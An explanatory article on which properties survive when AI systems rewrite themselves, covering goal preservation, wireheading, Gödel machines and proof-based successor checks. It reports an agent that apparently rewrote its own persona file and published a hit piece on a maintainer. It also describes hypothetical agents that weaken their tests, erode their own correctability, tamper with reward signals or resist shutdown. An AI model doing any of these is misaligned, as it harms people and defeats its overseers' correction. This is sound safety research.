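# Which properties survive when AI systems rewrite themselves: the theory of invariants under self-modification

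## What does it mean for a property to survive self-modification?

An AI system modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), goals, tools or way of learning. The modified version is its successor, and so is any new system that it builds. An invariant is a property that, if it holds before a modification, also holds after it. The theory of invariants under self-modification is the study of which properties can be invariant, in which systems and under what assumptions. It draws on program verification, mathematical logic, decision theory and machine learning. The theory has practical use because people test AI systems before relying on them, and if a system modifies itself in between, the test results remain valid only for the properties that survived the change.

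The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better at producing the next. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Yampolskiy (2015) still described it as purely theoretical in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Milder self-modification has since become common. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Current agents keep memories, revise their own instructions and increasingly adapt while they run. Tallam (2026) points out in *Layered Mutability* that they thereby change the conditions under which they will act next.

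In February 2026, one such agent, MJ Rathbun, published a long article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Its anonymous operator ran it on OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous agents, and had set it to fix bugs in scientific software. The fullest account is The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, in which Shambaugh reprints the file that defined the agent's character. The agent reread this file in every session, and the file ended with an invitation to edit it. One line was "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when it had been added or changed. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, and he leaves open how much of the combative tone came from the operator and how much from the agent. The same file contained the safeguards, which were a ban on leaking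 private information and a rule that the agent must tell its user whenever it changed the text, and nothing protected them from being edited too.

Programmers commonly give a coding agent automatic tests and accept a change only if the tests pass. Suppose the operator had let the agent edit these tests as well as its instructions. The agent could loosen a test on Monday, and on Tuesday make a change that passes only because the test was loosened. Each edit may look harmless to a reviewer. To describe what went wrong, we have to treat the instructions and the tests as parts of a single changing object.

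### The definition

Let *s* stand for the whole state of the system: its code, goals, learning method and memory, along with whatever tests it applies to proposed changes. Let *F* be the modification rule, the procedure that proposes and accepts changes, so that *F*(*s*) is the state after one modification. A property *P* is invariant under *F* if, for every state *s*,

*P*(*s*) implies *P*(*F*(*s*)).

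If every modification preserves *P* and the starting state has *P*, then by induction every later version has it too. The argument needs both conditions, since preserving *P* does not guarantee that a system that starts without it will ever gain it.

Even if a system can rewrite its own modification rule, *F* can stay fixed. The rule is kept inside *s*, like any other part, and *F* stands for whatever carries the rule out, such as the computer that runs the agent. The effect of *F* then depends on the rule in *s*. The outside world also affects the result. In Tallam's version of the update rule, the next state depends on the present state, the current task, events in the environment and the agent's own action. The implication must then hold for everything the world might supply. For MJ Rathbun, that included Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agent had spent some time early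 on, according to its operator.

A property can also hold forever in one system without being an invariant. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a rule adds *y* to *x* at each step. Starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, *x* never falls below zero. Yet "*x* is at least zero" is not an invariant, because the state with *x* = 0 and *y* = −1 has the property and loses it at the next step. The stronger property "*x* and *y* are both at least zero" is an invariant, and it implies the weaker one. An AI system's present conduct is like *x*, and the dispositions that shape its next version are like *y*. "Behaves honestly" is therefore unlikely to be an invariant by itself and needs an added condition on which changes the system accepts.

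### Loops, and programs that rewrite themselves

Computer scientists have reasoned in this way about ordinary programs since the 1960s. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that, for every command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is also true. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the program starts at a connection whose proposition is true, the proposition at each connection it reaches is true at that time. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) turned the method into rules for program text. His rule of iteration covers a loop that repeats a piece of program *S* as long as a condition *B* holds. If running *S* when *P* and *B* are both true always leaves *P* true, and *P* is true before the loop starts, then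 *P* is true and *B* is false when the loop ends. Programmers now call *P* a loop invariant.

Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder *r* to *x* and a quotient *q* to 0. As long as *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. When it divides 17 by 5, the pair (*r*, *q*) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). At every step *r* + 5*q* is 17, which is why the final remainder and quotient are correct. The invariant does not guarantee that the loop stops. Floyd needed a separate argument for that, based on a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. Similarly, an invariant under self-modification does not guarantee progress, because a system may keep all its good properties without ever getting better at its work.

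The method requires checking the loop body only once, because every pass runs the same code. A self-modifying system breaks that assumption. One pass may rewrite the code that the next pass runs, so the proof must cover every version of the code that could arise. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, noted that existing verification methods, including Hoare's logic, assumed that the program in memory was fixed. They instead treated machine code as ordinary data, so that one can state and prove assertions about it as about any other data structure. They proved their framework sound in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and certified a series of working examples.

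Self-modification does not in itself make proof impossible, then, but progress has been slow. Nearly two decades later, Buzzetti (2026) still finds few ways to prove self-modifying programs safe. *Smocq* offers a fully worked toy example and a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while that software is running. These programs also differ from a learning agent. Someone who writes a boot loader or a just-in-time compiler, two of the uses that Shao and colleagues list, knows roughly what kind of code it will load or generate, but nobody has such a description of everything an AI agent might turn itself into.

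Yampolskiy's survey covers a wide range of self-modification. At one end, computer viruses scramble their own text to escape detection but keep the same underlying algorithm. At the other, recursive self-improvement could replace most of the source code several times over, which leads Yampolskiy to ask what "self" refers to once the original code is gone. An invariant for a system of that kind has to concern what the code does, because no particular line of code need survive.

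### Four strengths of claim

An exact invariant is a yes-or-no property that every modification preserves. A conserved quantity is a number that no modification changes, so that *Q*(*F*(*s*)) = *Q*(*s*), as with *r* + 5*q* in the division. Every conserved quantity yields exact invariants ("the total is 17"), but the reverse does not hold. In the same program, "the remainder is never negative" is an exact invariant, although the remainder itself drops from 17 to 2. A system can also gain an exactly invariant property but not lose it. If honesty is invariant, a dishonest system may still become honest, whereas a conserved quantity can neither rise nor fall.

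Observation alone rarely establishes an exact invariant. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models wrote a decision rule for six software modules and then modified it once, with validation. The modified rule accepted three of six proposals, up from two, and the invariants the experimenters had declared still held. This is evidence about one step from one starting state, but a property is an exact invariant only if every step from every state that has the property preserves it.

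An approximate invariant may shift a little at each modification but stays within a stated bound or probability. The bound has to cover the whole series of modifications, because if each change may move a property by a small amount *ε*, then *n* changes may move it by *n* times *ε*. A shift that is acceptable once may be too large when repeated ten thousand times. This gradual movement is called drift. Tallam measures it as a weighted sum of the distances between the earlier and later states of each layer of an agent, from its original training to its memory and weights. He compares this with the drift that overseers can observe, which may be much smaller.

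The weakest claim is that a property holds at the start. Tallam puts the alignment that developers train into a model in this category. He calls it an "initial condition", which still influences an agent that keeps changing but no longer governs its whole course. In a small experiment, he gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. He then replaced these with instructions to be brisk and decisive, let the agent gather memories under them, and restored the original instructions. A second model scored the agent's answers to five tasks for the brisk, decisive trait. The score was 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 after the edit with memories, and 5.4 after he restored the original instructions, so about two-thirds of the shift outlasted its apparent cause. The experiment shows that restoring an agent's instructions can fail to restore its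 behavior, but it covered only five tasks and one family of models, so it is little evidence of how common this is.

### Which properties people want to keep

Any system has many trivial invariants, such as being a program, so the choice of *P* matters. The oldest candidate is the system's goals. Theorists usually describe these with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and goal preservation means that every successor scores outcomes by the same rule. Another candidate is honesty, which means that what the system tells people matches what it represents as true. A rewrite can break this match by changing either one. Correct reasoning, in the sense of never deriving a falsehood from truths, matters especially because a system may use its reasoning to vet the next change, and an error there can let through changes that destroy all the other properties.

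Limits on resources are easier to measure. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) imagines a model world in which computing power grows slowly at a fixed rate. He would like this world to have the property that a community of programs does not increase its share of that computing power, even without outside restraint.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) combines the ability to learn and the acceptance of correction into one property, called teachability. A self-modifying agent is teachable if, after any permitted sequence of changes to itself, it can still take in new information from people, including corrections and revised goals, and let it affect what it does. The paper divides the learner into what it can represent, how it updates, how it decides which self-edits to accept, what it remembers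 and what it treats as reward. Correction can fail at several of these points without the agent resisting it. In the paper's simplest example, a learner has one channel for task reward and another for human correction, and its self-edits gradually shrink the weight on the correction channel towards zero. The learner keeps improving at its tasks and its update procedure still runs, but the corrections it receives affect it less and less.

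Some of these properties conflict. If a system's utility function is an exact invariant, nobody can correct it, so anyone who wants both goal preservation and teachability must either give up some of one or write deference to correction into the goals. Bukatin doubts that anyone can fix the list of invariants in advance. He thinks the system will have to discover and refine them as it changes, together with the people and other AI systems around it. That process must then have invariants of its own, such as staying fair. He also expects many desirable properties to come in degrees, so a system can often satisfy them only approximately.

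### Bukatin's two difficulties

Michael Bukatin, who works on neural networks that can rewrite their own connections, asked the general question in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?* He had found one paper, a 1995 study by Yuan Chongyi of self-modifying nets, which extend the diagrams called Petri nets. Google Scholar listed four citations of it. A commenter pointed him to "tiling agents", a line of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on agents that have no motive to change certain of their properties in their successors, but Bukatin already knew of it. He had found nothing more when he published his essay in February 2024. He describes the essay as a sketch of a research programme. In it he advises keeping changes gradual, makes some proposals for populations of AI systems, and warns that experiments could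 produce the runaway improvement they were meant to study. He also identifies two obstacles.

He calls the first the transitivity problem. A system may carefully check that its successor has the property *P* without knowing whether that successor will check the next one as carefully. An honest successor with no disposition to keep its own successors honest satisfies *P*, but later versions may not. Bukatin concludes that the invariant has to combine *P* with a disposition to preserve both *P* and the disposition itself. This strengthens the invariant in the same way as the step from "*x* is at least zero" to "*x* and *y* are both at least zero", except that the new clause refers to itself.

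The definition is sound despite its circularity. For any property *P*, let *S* be the set of states from which *P* holds now and at every later step. If a state is in *S*, so is the next state, because the next state's future is part of the current state's future. *S* is therefore an invariant, and it is the largest invariant whose states all satisfy *P*. In some systems *S* is empty. When it is not, its members are hard to recognise, because nobody can run a system for ever to see whether *P* fails. Recognising them requires finding some feature of the present state that guarantees *P* will hold at every later step.

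The second obstacle, imperfect transitivity, remains even when every version gives as much weight to preserving the property as the last did. No check is perfect, and small chances of failure accumulate. Suppose each modification has an independent 1% chance of permanently destroying the property. The chance that the property survives 100 modifications is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 1,000 modifications, it is about 4 in 100,000. A smaller constant chance of failure only delays the loss. At one in a million per modification, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after a million modifications.

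Bukatin's answer is that the chance of failure at each step must fall quickly enough as self-improvement goes on. The required rate follows from elementary probability. If the chance of failure at step *n* is 1% divided by *n*² (1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and about 0.11% at the third), the property has about a 98% chance of surviving infinitely many modifications. If the chance of failure is instead 1% divided by *n*, the property has zero probability of surviving forever, although its probability of surviving through step *n* declines extremely slowly.

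| Chance of failure at step *n* | Survival after 100 steps | After a million steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by *n* | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% divided by *n*² | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If failures are independent and the chance *p*ₙ of failure at each step *n* is below 1, the property has a positive chance of lasting for ever exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The survival probability is the product of the factors (1 − *p*ₙ). Each factor is at most *e* raised to the power −*p*ₙ, so the product is at most *e* raised to minus the sum, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the chances of failure from some step onwards add up to less than one half, so the property survives all those steps with probability greater than one half. The finitely many earlier factors are all positive, so the whole product is positive.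 This probability may still be low, so safety requires the sum to be small as well as finite. For a system that will modify itself only a known number of times, the relevant sum is the one over those steps.

The calculation treats every failure as final, which fits the disasters Bukatin has in mind. Lesser losses may be reversible. If a system had a constant 1% chance of losing a property at each step, and a 50% chance of regaining it at each step after a loss, it would have the property about 98% of the time in the long run. But something has to notice the loss and undo it, and in Tallam's experiment, restoring the old instructions reversed only about a third of the change.

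Independence is the other assumption, and relaxing it can make survival much more likely. However the failures depend on one another, the chance of at least one is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose that the same checker vets every modification, and that the only danger is a 1% chance that this checker has a fatal flaw. The property then has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of steps, because every step shares the same risk. A mathematical proof that covers all future modifications is appealing largely for the same reason. Its assumptions may be wrong, but that risk does not grow with each new version.

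## Would a rational agent keep its own goals?

An agent deciding whether to replace its goal has to compare the futures with and without the change, and its present goal is the only standard it has. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist, who suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent predicts that books will burn if it agrees. That would be a disaster by its present goal, so it refuses, even though its later self would count the fires as a success.

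A self-modification matters more than most decisions because it affects everything the agent does afterwards, whether it speeds up an algorithm or botches a change to the agent's goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about his Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), Schmidhuber held that the machine could rewrite its utility function only if it first proved that the rewrite was useful according to its current utility function. If these arguments are right, goal preservation is an invariant that the agent itself enforces.

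*AI prediction case study 5* reviews Omohundro's argument and splits it into the weaker claim that a generic AI design could end up with such drives and the stronger claim that it very likely would. The review finds strong evidence for the weaker claim. The stronger claim depends heavily on the details of how the agent evaluates its future.

### An agent that can change anything about itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues model an agent that acts in steps. The agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. Each action combines a move in the outside world with the choice of a policy for the next step. The environment then returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. An agent that always chooses its current policy again never modifies itself. In a second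 version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whichever one is best by that function.

The utility function *u* gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes each step count for γ times as much as the one before. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10.

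Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a program with a fixed learning rule follows a single policy even though its response to a given situation changes with experience. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what real systems can do. Everitt and colleagues chose this assumption because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when every change is available will also refrain when it has fewer options.

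They also assumed modification-independence, which means that the agent's scores and its predictions about the world depend on its moves and percepts but not on how it has rewritten itself. The utility function therefore gives no bonus or penalty for self-modification itself, and the environment cannot react to it.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. After the swap, every move would have the same utility, so suppose that the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step, as measured by its original utility function.

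Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Scored by the new goal, swapping is worth 1 × 10 = 10. Scored by the current goal, swapping is worth 0.6 for the present move, which the agent still chooses well, plus 0.9 for all the careless moves that follow, or 1.5 in total. What the agent does depends on which calculation it makes:

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its later moves from | Keep | Swap | Decision |
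|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | its current policy | 6 | 10 | swaps |
| Ignorant | its current goal | its current policy | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current goal | the policy it will have then | 6 | 1.5 | keeps |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem about each type. For hedonistic agents, switching to a goal that is always fully satisfied is optimal in every environment, because it attains the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). After this swap, the chess agent performs at 1.5 by the designer's standard. It may be indifferent to being switched off, or in the worst case it may act only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score.

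An ignorant agent ignores the fact that a new policy would change its later moves. Self-modification provably makes no difference to its estimate of value, so it may or may not rewrite itself. It could damage its own circuits by accident. Designers produce agents like this when they assume actions affect only the outside world.

The theorem about realistic agents formalizes Omohundro's argument. If the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent could choose its original policy instead, which does at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, the original policy has a higher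 expected value, so choosing that successor would not be optimal.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the result holds only "almost surely" (with probability 1). If an agent is certain an event will never happen, it expects to lose nothing from having a successor that would handle that event badly. The objection doesn't apply when every percept has positive probability, as in both papers' definitions, but it matters for any agent that rules some possibilities out completely.

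The invariant in this theorem is behavior that is optimal under the original goal, so the utility function may change. The agent could halve every score, which would not change its preferences among policies, or rewrite its code to run faster. Its later policies may also act badly in situations that they should never reach. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

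### Corrupted inputs

That last possibility is a form of wireheading, named after rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centers through a wire. The agent keeps its utility function but corrupts the information that goes into it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the agent a "delusion box", which can replace its observations with anything it likes. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose goal is to receive reward, can use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

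Whether it does so depends on its estimate *p* of the probability that the box exists. In Hibbard's reconstruction of the argument, using the box is worth at least *p* per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*), where *r* is the average reward the agent would otherwise earn. If *r* is 0.6, using the box is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 71%, and the agent can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring its surroundings. Similar arguments apply to agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves as expected, because it learns nothing about the world from false observations.

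Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which means the agent can die. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code.

The companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), is about agents that choose their own next program. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment from this work, which shows that an agent can keep its goal and still destroy its ability to pursue it. Someone offers the agent a larger reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself permanently unable to act. A utility maximiser accepts because the offer best serves its current goal, but if the offer was false, it can do nothing to recover.

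Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. In one of his examples, the world contains a switch that the agent can predict on three steps out of four and that is random on the fourth. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it keeps watching the switch, it averages 0.875, because it is right on the three predictable steps and half the time on the fourth. If it feeds itself a false signal, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. If the utility function referred to the signal instead, the agent would tamper with its observations, because it could supply a matching signal and score 1 every time.

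Hibbard demonstrated this in two examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. The designer has to describe the switch in advance, and the description may match nothing in the agent's learned model. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model also gains nothing by continuing to observe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) raises a more basic objection. A utility function can refer to the state of the world and still reward delusion, if it refers to the reward signal as it appears after the agent has altered it. Hibbard replied that his functions differ in spirit from those in the objection. Either way, the function must refer to the right part of the world, because the agent's own sensors are part of the world too.

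Hibbard also proved that his agent will not modify itself if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The last assumption is strong enough that even the ignorant agent in the table would keep its goal, because a tie at 6 offers no improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, and their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

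### Agents that make small mistakes

All of these results concern perfect optimisers. Tětek and colleagues kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but let the agent fall short of the best available choice by a small amount ε. They call such an agent an ε-optimiser. If it starts out within ε of the best possible value, the expected future value that it has lost by step *t* is at most

min( ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

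Discounting makes the first term grow exponentially. Measured from the start, a loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. The agent's choices may lose it up to ε in total by this measure, so the loss at step *t* may be as large as ε divided by γ^(*t*−1). The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of the maximum value of 10, the permitted loss starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, the permitted loss takes roughly 920 steps to reach the maximum, which is now 100.

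Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can lose about this much. Their example agent has two possible actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and hands over to a new policy at each step. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action. Discounted back to the start, the total loss is less than 0.01, so the initial agent is an ε-optimiser. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best choice in every situation never loses more than ε at any step. If an agent can modify itself, a small initial error can include choosing successors that make much larger errors.

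Mistaken knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect optimisers with three kinds of error:

- If the agent's utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers as before, that is 0.2 out of 10.
- If its predictions are off by up to ε, measured by the largest error in the probability of any set of percepts, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65 out of 10.
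- If it discounts the future too heavily, the limit depends on the gap between its discount factor and the correct one.

None of these limits grows with time. The agent acts perfectly by its slightly wrong standard, so it has no reason to create a successor that does worse by that standard, and each successor inherits the original error without enlarging it. But that error may be large to begin with, and a constant limit on misalignment is reassuring only if it is low. Suppose that the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It would prefer a full score for the next six steps, followed by nothing, to most of the reward of a very long future, and the formula for the limit allows it to lose about 87 out of a possible 100.

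How worrying the exponential result is depends on why the agent discounts. If people really care less about the distant future, the loss is never more than ε by their own standard. If they discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the later losses matter in full. Tětek and colleagues think the second case is more likely.

The analysis also concerns the worst case, in a model where nobody corrects the agent. Most imperfect agents may do far better. The analysis does not settle whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own unreliability would be more reluctant to modify itself. The bounds do establish that near-perfect optimisation at the start guarantees very little about the distant future, so a small initial error does not ensure the approximate invariant that safety would need.

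### When changing the goal pays

Even a perfect optimiser sometimes has reason to change its goals. Omohundro lists three such cases, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. In the most important case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the function to potential attackers. Taking revenge would leave the agent worse off, but if the attackers believe the threat, it may never have to.

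Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argue that an agent will usually change its goal only if it cares how others treat it, if others can at least partly observe its goal, and if it expects the change to serve its old goal. When others respond to the goal itself, changing it can produce a response that no behavior under the old goal would. Otherwise, the agent could adopt whatever behavior best serves the old goal without changing that goal.

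Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3 of them. Once she has cooperated, the agent gains nothing more by giving her the reward, so it would break its promise. Alice can read its utility function and foresees this, so she does not cooperate and the agent gets 0. Now suppose the agent lets Alice see it add a penalty of 5 for breaking promises to its utility function. It would then rather give up 3 than lose 5, so Alice cooperates, and the agent ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 by its original utility function.

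This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because that theorem assumes modification-independence, which rules out Alice's response to the agent's modification. Hibbard's proof also excludes her by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Neither proof covers cases where others read an agent's program and respond to it. Such cases may be common in practice, since developers inspect their systems and other agents may learn to inspect them.

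Miller and colleagues describe several more such cases. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly prefers nothing to any share below $80 will probably get $80, but if both have that preference, they will get nothing. An agent that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies might make itself visibly hate green paperclips, so that the enemies make them to spite it.

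An agent also would not always choose to make itself honest. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the enemy will infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the enemy learns nothing and only raids the fields. If destruction is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the agent loses an average of 50 when it cannot lie and 10 when it can.

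Outside pressure can change a system's goals more directly. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on the same argument, suggests that a poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system defeated in war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed.

A series of such bargains can lead to an outcome that is very bad by the agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine one agent that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To seal an alliance, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip agent has approved both changes and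 now works against what it originally wanted. This is a new form of Bukatin's transitivity problem, since each version uses its own goal to check the next, but nobody checks the final version against the original goal.

When it first changes its goals, the agent could protect itself by adding a rule that it will never accept a later change that is worse by its original goal. But the rule would make it a less trustworthy ally, because its partner would know that it still judged changes by the old goal. How much an agent would change its goals depends on its surroundings. An agent that is much more powerful than everyone else has little reason to bargain with its goals. Miller and colleagues expect that agents in ruthless competition for survival might give up almost all of their goals, unless they can agree on a limit.

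### Bad goals and missing goals

When the theorem about realistic agents does apply, an agent preserves a bad goal as effectively as a good one. Preserving the goal then conflicts with being teachable, because a rational agent judges any correction by its current goal, and by that standard the correction is a loss.

Learning can suffer in the same way. Suppose designers want an agent to learn human values gradually, by updating its utility function as it observes people. A realistic agent judges each future update by its current utility function, so it has reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Designers could avoid this by keeping the goal fixed and letting only the agent's beliefs about it change. Hibbard describes such a proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and adjusts the probability of each based on what it observes.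 Everitt and colleagues see a similar danger in exploration. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore, and may then be stuck with false beliefs about the world.

The model also assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. An agent could be realistic in its values and still misjudge the effect of a change to its code. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next one to relax.

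Current AI systems may not contain an explicit utility function to protect. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs score well on some measure, but this does not guarantee that the network contains that measure or any other such function. The system may also lack a consistent standard for judging changes to itself.

Omohundro expects early AI systems to have goals that are only implicit in their algorithms, and he argues that they will try to make those goals explicit so that their successors can follow them. He also expects them to remove inconsistencies in their goals, since these waste resources. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles without being better off.

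But reversing any one of these three preferences breaks the circle, and each reversal makes a different city the favorite. The original preferences give no reason to choose one reversal over another, and the theorems about keeping a utility function don't help, because they apply only to an agent that already has one.

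## Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows how each possible successor would behave. A real agent would have to work this out from the successor's code, most reliably by proving it. If the agent accepts only changes it has proved safe, and every successor applies the same standard, safety should pass from each version to the next. But this argument has a gap, because an agent generally cannot use its own proof system to show that everything the system proves is true.

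### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) divides the machine's software into a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs of each operation, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

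The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and looks for a proof that running one now has higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved a target theorem. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The target theorem compares making the rewrite with continuing to run the present code, which includes continuing the search. The value of continuing therefore already reflects every rewrite the machine would find later, and if one of those were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber uses the same argument to explain what prevents later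 changes from being destructive. Because the target theorem compares whole futures, including later rewrites, a single proof covers the entire chain. If the machine could find such proofs, it would have solved Bukatin's transitivity problem.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It compares making a rewrite with waiting, for a given set of axioms and a given initial searcher, and does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The conclusion holds only if the axioms are true of the machine and its world. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

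In practice, the machine would find proofs for almost none of the rewrites that would help it, partly because the search would take too long. The initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and gives each one a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time. A proof that this program could write in one second might then take the searcher about 10^20 seconds, over 200 times the age of the universe. The search still counts as having an optimal order of complexity, because the factor of 10^20 stays the same however hard the proof is.

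A better theorem prover would find proofs faster, but it would still need suitable axioms. To prove that a rewrite helps a robot, the machine needs axioms that describe the robot's surroundings well enough to settle which version would do better over the rest of the robot's life. Nobody knows how to write down axioms that would imply that a particular change to a large neural network's weights makes the network more useful.

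Some beneficial rewrites may have no proof, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unproved, and these may include target theorems. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but thinks it matters little to a machine with a finite life. The machine also needs to prove only which option is better, not calculate how good each one is. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30, so it can prove that it should change its plans and leave now. In another, the environment rewards the agent for pressing a lever, and the agent can prove that it should break off a long set-up phase and start pressing. These are narrow improvements in situations that the axioms describe almost completely. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system built on language models, tests its changes instead of proving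 that they are beneficial.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) identified a problem that would remain even if the agent had perfect axioms and unlimited time. They considered agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way of doing this with proofs fails.

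*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the clearest version of the set-up. Its agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester proposes another action and a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The proof must be in a fixed formal system *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A second component, the verifier, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it takes the fallback.

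Anyone who believes that *T* proves only true statements can conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback in expected utility. The suggester can be highly capable but unreliable, because a suggestion that is worse than the fallback will not come with a valid proof.

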